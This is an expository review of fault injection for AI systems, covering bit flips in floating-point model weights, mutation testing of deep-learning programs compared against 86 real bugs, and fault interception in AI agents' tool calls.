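# What fault injection tools for AI systems can simulate, and how closely they match real failures

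## How fault injection works and how its realism is judged

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately putting a fault into a system to see how the system responds. Engineers first used it on computer hardware and later extended it to software bugs. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, including the models, the programs that train and run them, and the chips underneath. One reason to inject faults is that a dependable system can run for years between failures, so anyone who wants to study its failures has to cause them (Benso and Di Carlo, *The Art of Fault Injection*, 2011). But an injected fault only approximates a real one, so a system that copes with the injected fault may not cope with the real one.

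### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined the standard terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and is called active when it produces one and dormant otherwise.

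Suppose a memory cell in a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) is broken and always reads as 1. The fault is dormant while programs store a 1 there. Then a language model loads, and one of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, should have a 0 in that cell. The weight now has the wrong value, which is an error. The GPU multiplies the wrong weight by its inputs and passes the incorrect results to the next layer. The error may shrink as it passes through the layers, so that the model still picks the same next word. If it instead changes the answer that a user receives, the system has failed.

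Avižienis and colleagues add that the failure of one component acts as a fault on whatever depends on it. For the model, memory that returns a wrong number is an external fault. An injection tool can therefore start partway along the chain, overwriting the weight directly without simulating the broken cell. This saves a great deal of work, but the tool's builder has to guess what errors a broken cell would have produced, and much of the doubt about realism comes from that guess.

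Many errors never turn into failures. Spare parts or checks may catch them, or the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Software bugs can also run without causing a failure. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) put bugs into OpenStack, an open-source system for running computing clouds, and then had it create and use a virtual machine. Of the 43 bugs generated by a rule-based tool, 39 were in code that this workload executed, and 21 led to an observable failure. The other 18 executed bugs caused no observable failure, and the experiment could not establish whether OpenStack tolerated them, the workload did not depend on what they changed, or the changed code was equivalent to the original.

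### An injection experiment, step by step

Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026), in *BitIR*, tested whether the same fault has the same result on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. They first ran each of eight test programs without a fault (the "golden run"), saved the output, and repeated the run to confirm that the output was identical to the last bit. Next they listed every place in the GPU code where a number could go wrong, and every bit of that number, which gave about 141,000 pairs of place and bit. For each pair they flipped the bit, compiled the altered program, ran it, and compared its output with the golden run. Decimal results counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Normal runs averaged under 35 seconds, and a run that lasted longer than 200 seconds counted as hung. They also repeated a sample of the injections, and only 1.42% of these changed outcome between runs.

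Few experiments can test every fault in this way. Benso and Di Carlo express the number of possible faults as M × L × T, where M is the number of fault types, L the number of locations, and T the number of moments at which a fault could occur. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion possible single-bit faults in its weights alone, at every moment of its operation. Researchers therefore sample faults and repeat the injection many times.

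Language models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) switched off that randomness in their injection tool, LLMFI, so that the same prompt always led to the same answer. They injected ten faults per test question, one at a time, and compared the model's accuracy on 13 tasks with its accuracy in golden runs. This comparison only works if the model is good at the task without faults. On questions in languages that the models handled barely better than chance, the faults made little measurable difference, but that doesn't show the models were resilient.

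Each run ends in one of several ways. If the output matches the golden run, the fault was masked. If protective hardware repaired the damage, the error was corrected. A common memory protection stores extra check bits with the data. It can repair any single wrong bit in a block, but it can only detect two wrong bits, not repair them (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026, *RangeGuard*). An error that is detected but can't be repaired is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). The hardware raises an alarm, and the program usually stops. DUEs are routine in large-scale training. *RangeGuard* cites Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, about once every 18 hours. A program can also hang, neither finishing nor stopping, or finish normally but give a wrong result without warning, which is called silent data corruption (SDC).

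Silent failures are easy to miss in experiments as well as in service. OpenStack sometimes returned a success code even though the resource it created was unusable. De Rosa and colleagues detected this only because they tested the resource separately, for instance by writing to a virtual disk and reading it back. An experimenter who records only crashes and error messages will count such runs as masked.

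Outcome rates also depend on the program and the machine, so a resilience figure measured on one make of GPU is a poor guide to another. Dunlavy and colleagues tested eight programs on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD. In the one machine-learning program, the NVIDIA GPU masked 54.1% of the faults, the Intel GPU 66.7% and the AMD GPU 0.7%, and 81.5% of the AMD runs crashed or hung. Across all eight programs, the same fault led to the same outcome on all three GPUs in only 10.4% of cases. The fault was identical only in the shared code that each manufacturer's compiler turns into instructions for its own GPU, and the differences arose after that point.

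### What a fault model specifies

A fault model is a tool's set of assumptions about what goes wrong, where, when and for how long. In LLMFI, one component sets the type of fault (a flipped bit in a stored weight or in a computed value), another finds the location in the model, and a third sets when the fault occurs, for example while the model processes the prompt or generates the twentieth word.

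The textbook chapter *Robust AI* divides hardware faults into three kinds by duration. Transient faults occur once, intermittent faults come and go, and permanent faults last until someone repairs or replaces the part. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to model transient and permanent faults. A bit flip models a transient fault, and writing a new value to the same place removes it. A stuck-at fault models permanent damage, so the bit reads the same whatever a program writes there.

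How long an error lasts matters, even when the disturbance that caused it was brief. When Huang and colleagues corrupted one computed value while the model was reading the prompt, average accuracy on a programming test fell from 42.4% to 40.2%. When they corrupted a weight, which stayed wrong for the whole answer, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2%.

According to Benso and Di Carlo, many tools inject a single transient bit flip partly because it is the easiest fault to inject. The tool pauses the program, changes a bit and lets the program continue. Such flips also occur in real hardware and are a growing concern as circuits shrink. Imitating a permanent fault is slower and harder to get right, because the tool has to reapply the fault each time the program overwrites it.

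A fault model can place faults in many parts of an AI system besides memory. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and sorted them into six layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | The interface that receives requests from users and other programs | A request contains a number where the service expects text |
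| Model | The neural network and the settings for its training | A developer picks an unsuitable loss function, the measure of error that training reduces |
| Framework | General software for building models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow | The component that loads data uses up memory until it crashes |
| GPU toolkit | Software through which programs use the GPU, such as NVIDIA's CUDA | A GPU program reads outside its own memory |
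| Platform | Software that shares a cluster of machines among jobs | The scheduler gives a job too little memory |
| Hardware | Chips, memory, network links, power and cooling | A memory cell is stuck at 1 |

Tools inject faults into these layers in different ways. Some create mutants, which are versions of a dataset, program or model that each contain one artificial defect. Others intercept what passes between two components and delay, drop or alter it. Still others simulate broken hardware, or disturb the network, the machines or the physical surroundings.

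### What one flipped bit does to a number

AI models mostly compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit s, a group of exponent bits e that set its scale, and a group of mantissa bits m that hold its digits. For ordinary values the number is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where the bias is a fixed offset that allows for negative exponents. Two 16-bit formats are common. FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. BF16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and a bias of 127, so it covers a much wider range with fewer digits.

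The number 0.5 is 2^(−1), which FP16 stores with an exponent field of 14, or 01110 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 16. Flipping that bit changes the stored exponent to 30, and the number becomes 2^15.

| Format | Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, mantissa | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | none | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | lowest mantissa bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
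| FP16 | top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| BF16 | none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| BF16 | top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Ko and colleagues work out a general rule for how much a flipped exponent bit changes a number. If exponent bits are counted from zero at the low end, changing bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^p), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. That factor is 2 for the lowest bit, 65,536 for the top bit in FP16, and about 3.4 × 10^38 for the top bit in BF16. (Flips that leave the exponent all zeros or all ones are exceptions, because the formats reserve those patterns for tiny numbers, infinity and "not a number".) When a flip divides the number, the error is never larger than the number itself. A flipped mantissa bit changes the number by at most half its value.

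Experiments on whole models match the arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft language model, scores 84.0% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. When Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an FP16 value, the score fell to 62.8%. Flipping any other bit left it at 80.5% or higher. They also found BF16 the least resilient of the formats they compared. For training, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports measurable harm only from flipped exponent bits, not sign or mantissa bits, though it tested a very small model of 60 million weights.

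Attackers can also exploit this sensitivity. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious fault from outside the system an attack, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes attacks that change a few chosen bits in a model's weights. One method, Rowhammer, repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. The damaged weight may look the same as one struck by a stray particle. But if all bits are equally exposed, an accidental flip in a 16-bit number hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, while an attacker can aim for it every time. Average results from random flips therefore don't show how well a model withstands deliberately chosen ones, so reliability research, which deals with accidents, needs different evidence from security research.

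### Three questions about realism

A fault injection tool's coverage is the share of known failure types that it can produce. A tool that flips bits in weights, for example, cannot imitate a lost network connection or a badly chosen loss function. Even a very exact method can have limited coverage. Radiation tests, in which a real chip runs in a particle beam, reach only the hardware layer. Ruospo and colleagues rate these tests as the most exact and most expensive way to study hardware faults, and place changes to numbers in software at the cheap and inexact end.

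A tool with good coverage can still inject faults whose effects differ from those of real ones. Any bit-flip tool can produce silent data corruption. But *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which draws on more than three million hours of simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and that other faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number". *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults in language-model training, also warns that a hardware fault may not reach the software as one independent flip. Huang and colleagues defend the single flip as the smallest disturbance worth studying, and note that not every part of a GPU has full error correction. When they flipped two bits in the same weight instead, average accuracy over the 13 tasks fell from 64.0% to 61.9%, so the simplification made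 a fairly small difference in that case.

Software faults have a similar problem. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella and Cotroneo (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments with a tool whose rules were based on real developers' bugs. Up to 72% of the injected bugs were unlike those that survive into finished software, because the ordinary test suite caught them consistently. The types of bug were realistic, but many were in places where developers would soon have noticed them.

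Realism depends partly on whether a tool injects each kind of fault as often as it really occurs. If the proportions are wrong, the tool can reproduce the effect of every single fault correctly and still get the total wrong. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered Phi's BoolQ score by about 21 points. If flips fall evenly on all 16 bits and only that one does harm, the average loss is 21 ÷ 16, or about 1.3 points, which is close to what Huang and colleagues measured with faults at random locations. If real faults struck that bit one time in four, the average loss would be more than 5 points, and the experiment would have understated it fourfold even though every flip it injected was realistic.

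Benso and Di Carlo warn of the same problem in choosing where to inject faults. If a sample treats all lines of a program alike, a function that runs a million times gets no more weight than one that runs once, so they suggest weighting the sample by how much the system uses each part. Testing every possible fault does not solve this either. Intel's GPU hung in 7.1% of the injections by Dunlavy and colleagues, but that is a share of the faults they listed, in which a 64-bit memory address counts twice as much as a 32-bit number. Converting it into a hang rate for a working machine would require knowing how often each of those bits really flips.

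## Mutation testing compared with 86 real deep-learning bugs

Mutation testing is a form of fault injection that imitates programmers' mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small defect, and runs the program's tests on all of them. In an example from *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), the tool changes `if(x==y)` to `if(x!=y)`. A rule for making such a change is called a mutation operator. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program.

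Researchers use mutation testing mainly to grade tests, but they also use mutants as substitutes for real bugs. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), for example, uses them to compare tools that find and repair mistakes in deep-learning programs. Such comparisons can mislead if the mutants behave unlike real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants with 86 real bugs. It found that defects introduced before training resemble real bugs more closely than edits to a trained model do. Even so, the inputs that a typical mutant got wrong overlapped only modestly with those that the model with the real bug got wrong.

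### The competent programmer and the coupling effect

The case for mutants rests on two hypotheses from a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so real bugs are small departures from a correct program, like those that mutation operators produce. The coupling effect hypothesis is that a set of tests sensitive enough to catch every simple error will also catch more complex ones. If so, mutants don't need to imitate complex bugs.

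Evidence from ordinary software mostly supports the coupling effect. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies of Java projects and of production code at Google in which tests that kill mutants also tend to detect real bugs. Natella and Cotroneo's results are a reason not to overgeneralize, because many of the bugs they injected were easier for ordinary tests to catch than the bugs that survive into finished software.

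Both hypotheses are less likely to hold in deep learning. A developer writes the training program, but the model's behaviour comes from weights learned from data, and a one-word change to the program can alter all of them. Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same program produces a slightly different model each time. A test input may expose a bug in one of these models but not in another. Bugs can also be complex. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the 305 published bugs they analysed involved more than one change, and one involved 13.

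### Mutating a model before or after training

*DeepMutation* (2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. Some of its operators changed the training data or the training program, and others changed the finished model. The paper tested them on three models that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), and left comparing the mutants with human mistakes to future work. Later tools have mostly specialised in either changing the training data and program or changing the finished model.

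| Tool | Example operators | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCrime (before training) | Change labels | Gives some training examples the wrong label |
| | Remove training data | Deletes part of the training set |
| | Decrease learning rate | Makes each training step change the weights less |
| | Change loss function | Replaces the measure of error that training reduces |
| DeepMutation++ (after training) | Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to some weights |
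| | Weight shuffle | Rearranges some of the weights |
| | Neuron effect block | Sets the output of a neuron, one unit of the network, to zero |
| | Layer removal | Deletes a layer |
| MuFF (after training) | Weight inhibitor | Shrinks randomly chosen weights |
| | Neuron inhibitor | Shrinks the outgoing weights of chosen neurons |

DeepCrime has 24 working operators, which its developers drew from studies of 793 real deep-learning bugs. *DeepMetis* (2021), a tool that generates extra test inputs, uses DeepCrime partly because its operators are based on real bugs. To create a mutant, DeepCrime edits the data or the code and then trains the model from scratch. Because training involves randomness, it trains each mutant 20 times and compares the accuracies with those from 20 trainings of the original program. The tests kill the mutant if the difference is statistically significant and large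 enough to matter. For operators with adjustable strength, such as the percentage of data to delete, DeepCrime searches for settings that the tests can detect but that do not ruin the model.

DeepMutation++ skips the training and edits a finished model, which takes seconds. Its mutants are meant to represent developers' mistakes, unlike bit flips in stored weights, which also alter a finished model but imitate hardware faults. But no developer's mistake corresponds in any obvious way to a shuffled set of weights. The results can also be erratic. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) applied the same operator twice to one digit-recognition model, inverting the output of some neurons each time, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

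Kim and colleagues built MuFF to fix this. Its weight inhibitor replaces a weight w with w × (1 − λ), where λ lies between 0 and 1. This shrinks the weight without changing its sign, so a small λ produces a mild mutant. MuFF searches for a λ just large enough for the change to be detectable on the training data, and makes more copies of each mutant until their average accuracy stabilizes.

They judged the tools by sensitivity, which is how much the mutation score drops when inputs that are difficult for the model are removed from the test set. Averaged over four models, sensitivity was about 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. Ahmed and colleagues describe MuFF's sensitivity as slightly lower than DeepCrime's, which does not match these figures. High sensitivity means a mutant can distinguish strong tests from weak ones, but it isn't evidence that the mutant is realistic.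 When Kim and colleagues compared activity inside the networks, MuFF's mutants resembled one another and differed clearly from DeepCrime's, which copy known kinds of mistake.

### Where the 86 bugs came from

Ahmed and colleagues began with seven public collections of deep-learning bugs and used four. CleanML contains datasets with problems such as duplicates, missing values and outliers. DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML contain faulty training programs, each paired with a corrected version. The four collections list 221 bugs, of which 86 met the study's conditions.

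Most of the conditions were practical. The program had to run under one version of Python, come with test data and sort inputs into categories. The study excluded programs that crashed beyond recovery, because a model that never finishes training has no predictions to compare. For the same reason, it excluded all of SFData, a collection of mistakes in array dimensions. It dropped another collection because its code was too old, and a third because only one real bug was still available for download.

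Wrong training settings and wrong activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output) are the most common mistakes in the 86 bugs. Many of the bugs combine several mistakes. One digit-recognition program from DeepFD has the wrong activation function, the wrong loss function, and a poorly chosen learning rate and number of passes through the data. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, so it could not have produced that program, although one of its mutants might fail on the same digits.

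The CleanML bugs took more work to construct. That collection used older kinds of classifier, so Ahmed and colleagues instead trained a small three-layer network on each faulty dataset. They then cleaned the data by every relevant method and treated the best-performing version as the correct one. The errors in the data are real, but no developer had deployed the models trained on them.

### Two measures of resemblance

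For each bug, the researchers trained the corrected program, the buggy program and every DeepCrime mutant five times. DeepMutation++ edited the five trained copies of the corrected model in two setups. One used default settings and was repeated five times per copy, and the other used strengths ranging from 1% of the weights or neurons to all of them. The corrected model serves as the golden run. A test input kills a copy of a mutant if the matching copy of the corrected model classifies the input correctly and the mutant does not. The same rule applies to the buggy model.

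The killing probability (KP) of an input t is the share of the n copies that it kills:

KP(t) = (number of copies that t kills) ÷ n

With five copies it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Ahmed and colleagues then compare the probabilities for a mutant M with those for the real bug F, adding up over all test inputs:

CS = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) ÷ Σ KP_M(t)

IoU = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) ÷ Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))

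CS stands for coupling strength and IoU for intersection over union. Suppose there are three test inputs:

| Test input | Mutant | Real bug | Smaller value | Larger value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Then CS = 1.0 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71, and IoU = 1.0 ÷ 2.2 = 0.45. Coupling strength is high because the inputs that kill the mutant mostly expose the bug as well. IoU is lower because it also counts input 3, which exposes the bug in four trainings out of five but never affects the mutant. CS is useful for judging whether tests that kill the mutant would also catch the bug. Using the mutant in place of the bug requires a high IoU.

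CS is not enough by itself, because it can give a very weak mutant a perfect score. If input 1 killed the mutant in one of five training runs and the other inputs never did, CS would be 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, while IoU would be 0.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.11. IoU can never be larger than CS, because the two formulas have the same numerator and the denominator of IoU is at least as large. We therefore can't learn anything about the mutants from Ahmed and colleagues' finding that CS tends to exceed IoU.

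### What the comparison found

Ahmed and colleagues took the median score of each tool's mutants for each bug and counted which approach came out on top.

| Collection | Bugs | DeepCrime had the highest median CS | DeepCrime had the highest median IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 56 | 64 |

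On CS, DeepMutation++ came first on 9 bugs with its default settings and on 21 with varied strengths. On IoU, it came first on 1 and 21 bugs, respectively. DeepCrime's advantage was statistically significant on both measures and larger on IoU.

The absolute scores are much less impressive. Most DeepCrime operators had a median CS above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median IoU ran only from about 0.15 to 0.25. Suppose a mutant and a bug each always make the model fail on 100 inputs. They would share 40 of those inputs at an IoU of 0.25 and 26 at an IoU of 0.15. A typical mutant therefore misses most of the inputs that the real bug affects and causes failures on others instead. For some bugs in training programs, individual mutants came close to a perfect match, but a user who has no real bug for comparison cannot tell which mutants those are.

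Removing the validation data, which developers use to monitor training, was among the best operators on CS but only middling on IoU. Changing the dropout rate, the share of neurons that training switches off at random, had the highest IoU. Among DeepMutation++'s operators, the ones that altered weights or neurons did much better than the ones that altered whole layers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that DeepCrime's lead on IoU holds across all its operators, but this slightly overstates the result. DeepMutation++'s best operator, inverting neurons, had a median IoU of about 0.18, compared with about 0.15 for DeepCrime's weakest.

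Both tools did worst on faulty data. In CleanML, IoU never reached 0.4. DeepCrime can delete examples, add noise or change labels, but it has no operator for duplicate records or missing values. Editing trained weights resembles these problems even less.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

When two approaches had the same median, Ahmed and colleagues counted the bug as a win for DeepCrime because it more often produced individual mutants with very high scores. This is a weak reason, because DeepCrime also made far more mutants, with a median of 153 per bug compared with 30 and 16 for the two settings of DeepMutation++. The best of 153 mutants will tend to beat the best of 16 even if the tools are equally good. The same objection applies when Ahmed and colleagues play down several of DeepMutation++'s wins by pointing to DeepCrime's best mutants.

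The paper doesn't report how many ties there were, but it lists seven bugs for which both measures were close to zero. If all seven were ties, DeepCrime still won outright on a majority of the bugs, 49 by CS and 57 by IoU. The significance tests compare the medians, so the rule for ties does not affect them.

Those seven bugs also show that easy tasks can hide differences between models. One of the tasks had only about 20 training examples, and every DeepCrime mutant scored 100% on it, while the model with the real bug scored about 60%.

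Retraining may explain part of the gap. The buggy model and the DeepCrime mutants are each trained from scratch, whereas a DeepMutation++ mutant is an edited copy of the corrected model. Freshly trained models can fail on the same borderline inputs whatever defects they contain. Kim and colleagues separately trained 20 copies of a digit-recognition model and applied an operator that changed none of their predictions, yet the copies' predictions still differed on about 1% of the training images. A useful control would be to retrain an unchanged program from a different random start and score it as if it were a mutant. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of DeepCrime's lead comes from the realism of its defects.

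The 86 bugs are not fully independent. According to Jahangirova and colleagues, 34 of the 52 bugs in DeepFD come from the same sources as bugs in DeepLocalize. The study's list includes three bugs in a 16-layer model trained on 979 examples, one each from DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML. These look like three versions of one program, but the significance tests treat them as separate observations.

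Some of the test bugs may also overlap with those used to design DeepCrime. DeepCrime's operators come from earlier surveys of deep-learning bugs, and one of those surveys was a starting point for collecting the DeepFD bugs. DeepCrime may do less well on bugs from other sources.

The models were small, with 3 to 29 layers, and many were trained on standard teaching datasets such as MNIST. None was a large language model, and all the programs used Keras and TensorFlow. The results may not apply to PyTorch, to models that predict quantities, or to much larger networks.

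### How real the published bugs are

A study of realism also depends on the bugs it treats as real. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 3% of deep-learning bug reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, could be reproduced. Published bug collections are supposed to provide reproducible examples. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five collections, including the three that supplied the faulty training programs for the realism study.

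The five collections held 490 bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues set aside 185, for reasons such as dead links, missing code and "buggy" versions identical to the fixed ones. They checked the other 305 against four conditions:

- The buggy code matches the code in the original report.
- The fix matches the one in the original report.
- The training data is the data that the report describes.
- The training data is realistic, and not, for instance, a table of random numbers.

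Only 47 bugs (15.4%) met all four criteria. These included 29 of 68 from defect4ML, 11 of 38 from DeepLocalize and 2 of 36 from DeepFD. DeepFD supplied 25 of the 86 bugs in the realism study.

One bug in DeepLocalize differs substantially from the Stack Overflow post it was based on. The user's model of chemical toxicity predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The post did not include the original data, only some of the correct answers to illustrate the problem. DeepLocalize arranged those answers in eight columns and used them as the training data, so the model in this "real" bug learns from meaningless numbers.

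After waiving the two conditions on data for mistakes in array dimensions, where the data's content hardly matters, the researchers tried to reproduce 90 bugs. They reproduced 49 (54%), and 46 of those behaved the same way in all 20 repetitions. In other cases the "fixed" program did no better than the buggy one, or would not run.

About 84% of the bugs came from Stack Overflow, where posts often leave out part of the code or the data. Someone who turns such a post into a working example has to invent the rest, and Jahangirova and colleagues remark that the result is not very different from mutation by hand. This could have made DeepCrime's mutations look closer to real bugs than they are. Where the code in a collection differed from its source, the collection's creators had often changed the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the activation function or the loss function,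 and DeepCrime has operators for all of these.

Jahangirova and colleagues also found that DeepCrime could exactly recreate 62 of the 305 bugs (20%) if a user could apply several operators in turn. It could recreate only 1 of the 142 bugs in SFData, the collection of array mistakes that the realism study left out. Without SFData and a collection of bugs in TensorFlow programs, which DeepCrime cannot edit, the share rises to 43%. So the realism study measured fidelity on bugs that let a program finish training, and DeepCrime's coverage of bugs in general is much lower. This matters more for evaluating debugging tools, since developers also spend time on crashes, than for testing a finished classifier, since a program that crashes at the start never produces one.

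### The cost of realism, and attempts to reduce it

DeepCrime is slow because it requires retraining. In the timings by Kim and colleagues, one mutant took an average of 20,545 seconds (nearly six hours) with DeepCrime, 339 seconds with MuFF and 23 seconds with DeepMutation++, making MuFF about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. Another study, TEASMA, found that mutation after training was about 150 times faster than mutation before it. Ahmed and colleagues left MuFF out of their comparison because it had only two operators and no peer-reviewed publication at the time, so their comparison provides no evidence that its mutants are as realistic as DeepMutation++'s, let alone DeepCrime's.

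The realism study required training each DeepCrime mutant five times. A typical bug had 153 mutants, so it needed 765 training runs. If each run took a day, the mutants for one bug would take more than two years on one machine. That many runs is manageable for a network that classifies handwritten digits but infeasible for a large language model.

One remedy is to generate only high-quality mutants. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Makedonski (2026) scored each DeepCrime mutant on realism, using the IoU formula, and on resistance. A mutant is resistant if few inputs kill it and those inputs kill few other mutants. The two qualities were largely independent. Using the bugs from CleanML, DeepFD and DeepLocalize, they grouped similar operator settings into 123 families. They kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants scored at or above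 the median on both qualities.

They then tried the selection on the bugs in defect4ML, where it cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share of mutants that did well on both qualities rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, but the median realism barely changed. The test was not fully independent, because defect4ML took some of its bugs from earlier collections, including DeepLocalize.

Requiring mutants to be resistant excludes easily detected ones, which are of little use for improving a test set. But many real bugs are easy to detect, so the requirement is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants realistic substitutes. The selection removed every mutant that changed the number of passes through the training data, although that operator had been among the best on IoU in the earlier study.

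Language models offer another way to make mutants of ordinary code more realistic. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, 2026) describes SMART, a tool that finds similar bugs in a database of real ones and shows them to a language model, which then writes the mutant. The model has also had extra training on mutations paired with real bugs. The evaluation used 1,991 real Java bugs, far more than deep-learning researchers have.

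### Mutating applications built on language models

Developers who build on a language model usually don't train it, so there is little for DeepCrime's operators to change. They instead write the material around the model, such as its instructions and the list of tools it may use. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines operators for an AI agent's prompt, tools, underlying model and context. Some prompt changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, should not affect how a well-designed agent behaves, but deleting an instruction should, and a good test suite should detect the difference.

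*Mubric* (2026) applies mutation to a model's answers to produce better marking criteria for evaluations. A language model compares pairs of answers in which people or a grading system preferred one, and lists the defects in the other. *Mubric* groups the recurring defects into 201 operators, which a language model then applies to new answers. As with DeepCrime, the operators are based on defects that really occurred. But the language model decides how to make each change, so the same operator may produce quite different defects in different answers.

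In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) mutated applications in which several agents share the work. In an airline customer-service application, for example, one agent passes each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. Their 14 operators remove or redirect these handoffs, change which tools an agent may use, lift or add restrictions, and delete or swap agents' instructions. The researchers chose these operators to match mistakes seen in the code of agent frameworks and in issue reports. They made 1,084 mutants of ten applications and, because agents behave differently from run to run, repeated each test three times and took the majority result. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs.

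The best of three ordinary test suites killed 71.7% of the mutants when any change in the observed handoffs, tool calls or blocked calls counted as a kill. It killed 55.9% when only a forbidden tool call counted. A suite that exercised every agent, tool, handoff and restriction killed all of them, though Kahani and Bagherzadeh present it as an upper bound. These figures measure how well the suites detect mutants, not how closely the mutants resemble mistakes developers make in practice.

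The ordinary test suites did worst on deleted restrictions, catching 19% to 28% of them. Many of the deletions they missed may have been harmless, because in this set-up an agent still cannot use a tool after its restriction is deleted unless someone also adds permission to use it. Only a separate mutation operator, which makes both changes, lets a forbidden call succeed.

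## Intercepting the tool calls of AI agents

Interception alters what passes between an agent and its tools, whereas mutation changes the agent's own instructions or permissions. Interception can't simulate faults inside the model, such as a flipped bit in a weight, but it can simulate many failures of the outside services on which agents depend heavily. Of the interception tools built for agents, MCP-Injector has the best evidence behind its mix of faults, because the mix comes from bug reports of real failures. But bug reports over-represent faults that persist until someone fixes them.

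### Delays and errors between ordinary services

Engineers intercepted traffic between ordinary programs before they intercepted agents' tool calls. A large web application often consists of many small services that call one another over a network. A service mesh such as Istio places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, beside each service. Engineers can configure a proxy to delay or reject certain requests without changing the services' code.

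Istio's guide *Fault Injection* demonstrates this on a sample website about books. The product page calls a review service, which calls a ratings service. A rule delays every call to the ratings service by 7 seconds for one test user. This is within the review service's 10-second limit, but an error message still replaces the reviews after about 6 seconds, because the product page waits only 3 seconds for the review service, retries once and then stops trying. Istio's developers added this bug deliberately, but mismatched time limits can easily arise when different teams write the services.

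In the guide, the proxy also rejects requests with status code 500, a server error. According to a reference page, also titled *Fault Injection*, every rule must contain a delay, an abort or both. Neither fault produces a reply that looks normal but contains wrong information.

Incomplete replies matter more to an agent than to most programs. A conventional program will often reject a reply that lacks an expected field. An agent reads the reply as text and decides what to do next, so wrong information can go straight into its answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into messages between agents. When a message arrived without some of its required content, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, compared with 2.3% or lower when a message never arrived. Their scoring was strict, and a run could fail for missing evidence even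 if its final answer was right. Incomplete replies also occur in practice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes an audit of 15 scientific tools in which incomplete information was the main source of silent failures, though the audit did not measure how often such failures happen.

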